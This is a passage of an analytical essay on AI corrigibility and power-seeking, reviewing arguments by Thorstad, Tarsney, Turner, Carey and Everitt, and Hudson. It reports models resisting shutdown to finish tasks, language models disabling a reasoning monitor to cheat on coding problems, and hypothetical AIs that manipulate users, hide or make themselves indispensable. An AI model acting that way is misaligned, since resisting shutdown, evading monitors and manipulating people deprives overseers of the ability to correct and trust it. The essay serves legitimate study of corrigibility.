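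Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these two values swapped would rob her, but he could not easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks an AI system with a reasonable ability to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, would be in a similar position.

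The comparison assumes that training fixes an AI system's values about as firmly as upbringing fixed Thorstad's, including in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar question that assumption. As evidence that language models understand morality, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act as an agent with a long task to finish.

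Tarsney defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. He considers expected-utility maximisers with unknown goals and compares situations by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about in each. If one situation offers every distribution that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the additional distributions expand the agent's options in every direction, any such agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose that situation, and will accept some risk to reach it.

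Survival usually offers more in this sense, because a surviving agent could get the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing. This argument avoids the Dreamland problem because it doesn't count states. But it assumes that refusing to shut down and then sitting idle has the same outcome as shutting down, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation. If people have asked for the shutdown, they may react to a refusal, and an agent that values doing as they ask will see the two outcomes as different.

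Most real choices open some options and close others, so the prediction depends on the agent's goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the means to bring about its few favourites. Near-absolute power makes prediction easier because an agent with almost any goal could use it to get the outcome it wants. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt to gain such power is worth 0. An agent that expects 0.9 from cooperating with people will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, while one that expects 0.2 needs a chance of just over 20 percent. In a world with many powerful actors, where attempts have serious downsides and nobody can get close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may have little predictive value.

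Tarsney's and Thorstad's views are mostly compatible. Tarsney shows what to expect of an agent whose goals we know nothing about, and says he has no argument that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. Thorstad thinks we know enough about training to reject that comparison. They also differ over how much evidence a warning needs. Thorstad thinks a claim about catastrophe requires a correspondingly strong argument, while Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but an estimate of 50 percent would have to rest on evidence about how training shapes goals.

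Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models interfered with shutdown to finish a task, while others complied. Researchers disagree about whether the interference came from a tendency towards self-preservation or from confusion about which instructions took priority. Neither result confirms or refutes a theorem about most goals, because each experiment tests particular models with whatever goals their training gave them, and the theorem allows exceptions.

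## Non-obstruction as a reason to want correctable AI

In a 2020 essay, Turner asked why people want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction. He argued that even if engineers could make an AI pursue any objective perfectly, they couldn't give it the right one, because nobody knows exactly what people want. They would do better to build an AI that leaves people able to achieve many different goals, including whichever one they turn out to have. Turner called this property non-obstruction, and he thinks corrigibility is valuable mainly as a way to get it.

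### The pancakes game

Turner imagines a game in which a person first decides whether to switch an AI on. A goal P assigns a number to each way the game could end. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if, for every P in S,

V_P(on | pol(P), π) ≥ V_P(off | pol(P), π)

Here π is the AI's policy. The function pol takes a goal and returns the plan the person would follow if they had that goal. V_P is the person's attainable utility, the score they can expect, measured by P, if they follow pol(P) and the AI follows π. So the inequality requires that switching the AI on doesn't make the person worse off, whichever goal in S they have.

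The person's plan changes with their goal, but the AI has only one policy and can't observe the goal directly. In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the game ends. Each goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in some order, as in the Pac-Man example. With the AI off, the person gets 8.3 on average over the six possible goals. The table shows the results with the AI on.

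| With the AI on | Goals obstructed, out of six | Average attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| The AI picks pancakes | 4 | 5 |
| The AI picks donuts | 3 | 5 |
| The AI picks dogs | 3 | 5 |
| The person picks donuts or dogs | 0 | 8.3 |
| The person picks any of the three | 0 | 10 |

Every fixed choice obstructs some goals. If the AI picks pancakes, it lets down everyone who prefers one of the other two options. The last two rows show a changed game in which the AI hands the decision back to the person. The AI then obstructs nobody, even without knowing the person's tastes, because the person's own plan reflects them.

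The right-hand column measures the person's power much as POWER does, by averaging over many goals, but it uses the plans the person would really follow instead of optimal ones. An AI that obstructs no goal in S can't lower this average, however we weight the goals. But an AI could also raise the average while obstructing some goals, if it helped enough with others.

Calling an AI non-obstructive means little until we specify which goals are in S. An AI that maximises paperclips doesn't obstruct people who want only paperclips. Turner would leave torture out of S, since he doesn't object to an AI obstructing torturers. He also leaves out goals that no AI could satisfy, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

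### An AI that hides and an AI that moves too fast

An AI can have either non-obstruction or corrigibility without the other. Turner describes an AI that goes into hiding, compensates people for the little energy it uses, and destroys itself once they have built a friendly AI. It doesn't hamper anyone's goals, even though nobody can correct it. Another AI might be corrigible, in that it willingly accepts correction and never manipulates anyone, but it could still ruin people's plans by acting too fast for them to correct it in time.

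If people want non-obstruction, the hidden AI is acceptable and the fast one is not. Turner still recommends building AI systems that people can correct, because it would be very hard to show in advance that an AI won't obstruct any of a wide range of goals.

Turner's definition also covers manipulation without having to define it. Suppose someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever they had wanted at the start. The AI has made their purchase independent of their preferences, so it obstructs most of the preferences they might have had.

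### Problems with the comparison

The definition compares switching the AI on with leaving it off, which gives strange results if leaving it off would also end badly. If a hostile AI is about to kill everyone anyway, another AI that kills everyone first makes nobody worse off by this definition. Turner proposes comparing what people could achieve on their own over a limited period, such as a month or a year. This excludes the later disaster, but also any harm the AI does slowly.

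People can also do badly with the AI off because they make mistakes, as one reader of the essay pointed out. Suppose they can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan would achieve 100 percent of what is possible for Q but only 40 percent for P. An AI could tell them about a plan that achieves 99 percent for Q and 90 percent for P. Most people would want to know, but under the strict definition this advice is obstruction, because it lowers the result for Q by one point. Turner first replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He later agreed there was a problem and suggested allowing a small margin. If the AI had to preserve only 98 percent of what people could otherwise achieve, it could give the advice.

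Turner accepts that a well-meaning AI that accidentally sets off a nuclear bomb is obstructive, because the definition is based on outcomes. He also accepts that nobody can compute pol for a real person, so the definition gives engineers no procedure for building a non-obstructive system. But it suggests that they could look beyond corrigibility, for instance to methods that limit an AI's side effects or stop it from pursuing any objective too hard.

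Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the essay for his Alignment Newsletter, thought these methods made most sense if the danger comes from AI systems that maximise the wrong reward function. He didn't find that a very convincing account of the risk. Turner answered that his analysis concerns only the consequences of an AI's policy, wherever the policy came from. Shah agreed that the analysis wasn't wrong under other accounts of the risk, but expected it to be less useful. He preferred to study what an AI is trying to do, because an AI that is trying to help should behave well in many environments. Turner's reply defends the definition well, since the definition doesn't mention reward and so isn't affected by his later doubts about treating reward as a trained system's goal. But Shah's complaint is about usefulness, and the definition gives little help to someone who wants to know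 what kind of training produces such a policy.

Shah also thought corrigibility offers more than non-obstruction, because if an AI acts slowly enough, people can keep correcting it until it actively helps them. Turner largely agreed, but said this would depend on other conditions, such as how capable the people are.

### Shutdown instructability

Michael Dennis, who commented on a draft of Turner's essay, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved a version of this. In their model an AI acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI acts again, after which it either shuts down or keeps running. They call the AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

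- Obedience: the AI shuts down whenever the person requests it.
- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with it, given what they can observe.
- Caution: shutting the AI down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

To test for non-obstruction, Carey and Everitt change the person's goals, and the behaviour that follows from them, and check whether the person still does at least as well as if the AI had shut down. They prove that an AI passes for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it satisfies obedience and vigilance. A vigilant person with new goals still requests shutdown when it would help, and an obedient AI complies. But if the AI ignores even one request, we can invent a goal for which that lapse is a disaster. Turner's hidden AI therefore fails the test, even though it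 harms no ordinary goal, because some possible person would find it terrible that the AI was still running.

The equivalence leaves out caution, so an AI can pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose a person's well-being would be 0 if they had never switched the AI on. It is −1 while the AI runs and would fall to −5 if the AI shut down, because the person now depends on it. The AI passes the test that compares running with shutting down, because −1 is better than −5, but it fails Turner's original test, which compares −1 with 0.

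Carey and Everitt also consider an AI that shuts down when doing so would make the person better off, whether or not they ask. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says, because it has worked out what the user really wants. This serves the user well at first, but if they come to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot leaves them worse off than shutdown would. So an AI that correctly guesses people's present values can still obstruct them when their values change.

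None of this provides a practical method, because vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true values. Carey and Everitt point out that engineers who knew those values could simply build an AI to pursue them.

### Can an agent with goals be corrigible?

In 2021 Turner argued in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* that one way of defining corrigibility conflicts with maximising expected utility over outcomes. "VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms describe agents that maximise expected utility.

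In Turner's example, an agent has ten steps to move among three places, A, B and C, and its reward depends on where it finishes. After the first step, people will replace its policy with one that goes to A, unless the agent uses that step to disable correction. The agent is weakly corrigible if at least one optimal policy allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if every optimal policy does.

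If value depends only on the place and the three places have different values, allowing the correction is optimal only when A is the best place. A is best in a third of the ways to arrange the values, and that share shrinks as we add places. Even then the agent is only weakly corrigible, because it could disable correction and walk to A by itself.

People would also want to be able to send the agent to B or C. The agent is weakly corrigible to all three corrections only if each place is at least as good as the other two. That means all three are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

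We could instead let the reward depend on whether people corrected the agent. Suppose every ending after a correction is worth more than 10 and every other ending less than 10. The agent then prefers to be corrected, so if people would normally leave it alone, it does better by manipulating them into correcting it. Its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it can't value correction only when people freely choose it.

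In the comments, one reader objected that the proof fails if reward can depend on the agent's whole history. Turner agreed that he had proved the result only for this small environment with reward at the last step. He also described a reward function that mostly solves the example by ruling out the disabling action, but called it hacky. Another reader proposed compensating the agent for whatever it loses when people correct it, so that it neither seeks nor avoids correction. Turner replied that manipulation would still be one of its optimal policies. In 2023 he added a note saying that the post's narrow technical claims are correct, but that the post is practically irrelevant to alignment because it treats reward functions as goals.

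### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, ICML 2026) shows how to turn almost any goal into one that accepts correction. The method lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by going out of its way to prevent one. It then gives the agent a new goal, which immediately rewards each action with the long-run value the action would have under the old goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses. The agent also gets a fixed bonus for accepting updates. The new goal gives no weight to future rewards (a discount rate of 0), so the agent has no reason to protect them.

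Suppose a robot earns 32 for reaching a target, with γ = 0.95. The direct route takes ten steps and crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90 percent of the time. A detour of four steps lets the robot press a button that prevents requests. With a bonus of 8, and treating each route as a single action, the values are:

| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
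| Go directly, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The robot's best choice under the old goal is to refuse a request, but under the new goal it is to go directly and accept any request. The robot has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, even if none comes.

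Hudson proves that the new goal makes accepting updates optimal and does not reduce performance before the first update request. The proof assumes that the old goal gives no value to the agent having a particular goal. The performance result also assumes that what happens depends on the agent's actions, not on which goal it has. The agent still has no reason to avoid an action that blocks updates if it sacrifices nothing by taking it.

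The construction is compatible with Turner's shutdown theorem because the theorem is about most goals, not all. Hudson's goals are also outside the class the theorem covers, because they reward actions rather than long-run outcomes. The 2021 argument doesn't apply to them either, because the reward for an action depends on how the environment works and so isn't a fixed ranking of final states.

Hudson trained small neural networks in a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was an approved channel for requests. When the approved tile was active, agents with the new goal accepted shutdown in 89 or 92 percent of runs, depending on whether the other tile was also active. The tile sends a request only 90 percent of the time, so these rates are about as high as possible. Agents trained in four other ways accepted shutdown in fewer than 10 percent of runs. One group could not refuse, and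 most of its agents learned to press the button that prevented requests. In a second test, agents collected fruit and could accept an update that changed which fruit they wanted. Those with the new goal accepted 95 to 98 percent of updates, compared with about 5 percent for agents trained the standard way. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but accepted only 74 percent when it was scarce.

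The third test used three language models and coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would block the code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time, and a prompt describing the new goal reduced the rate to 1 percent. But in that prompt the models were instructed to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mainly shows that they followed an instruction. The grid experiments are better evidence for the method because those agents learned from reward, though in far simpler environments.

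The transformation provides only obedience, one of the three conditions for shutdown instructability. The other two, vigilance and caution, would have to come from the goal that engineers start with. As Hudson acknowledges, an agent that accepts every update could still do serious damage before anyone sends one, so the method doesn't solve the problem of Turner's fast-moving AI.
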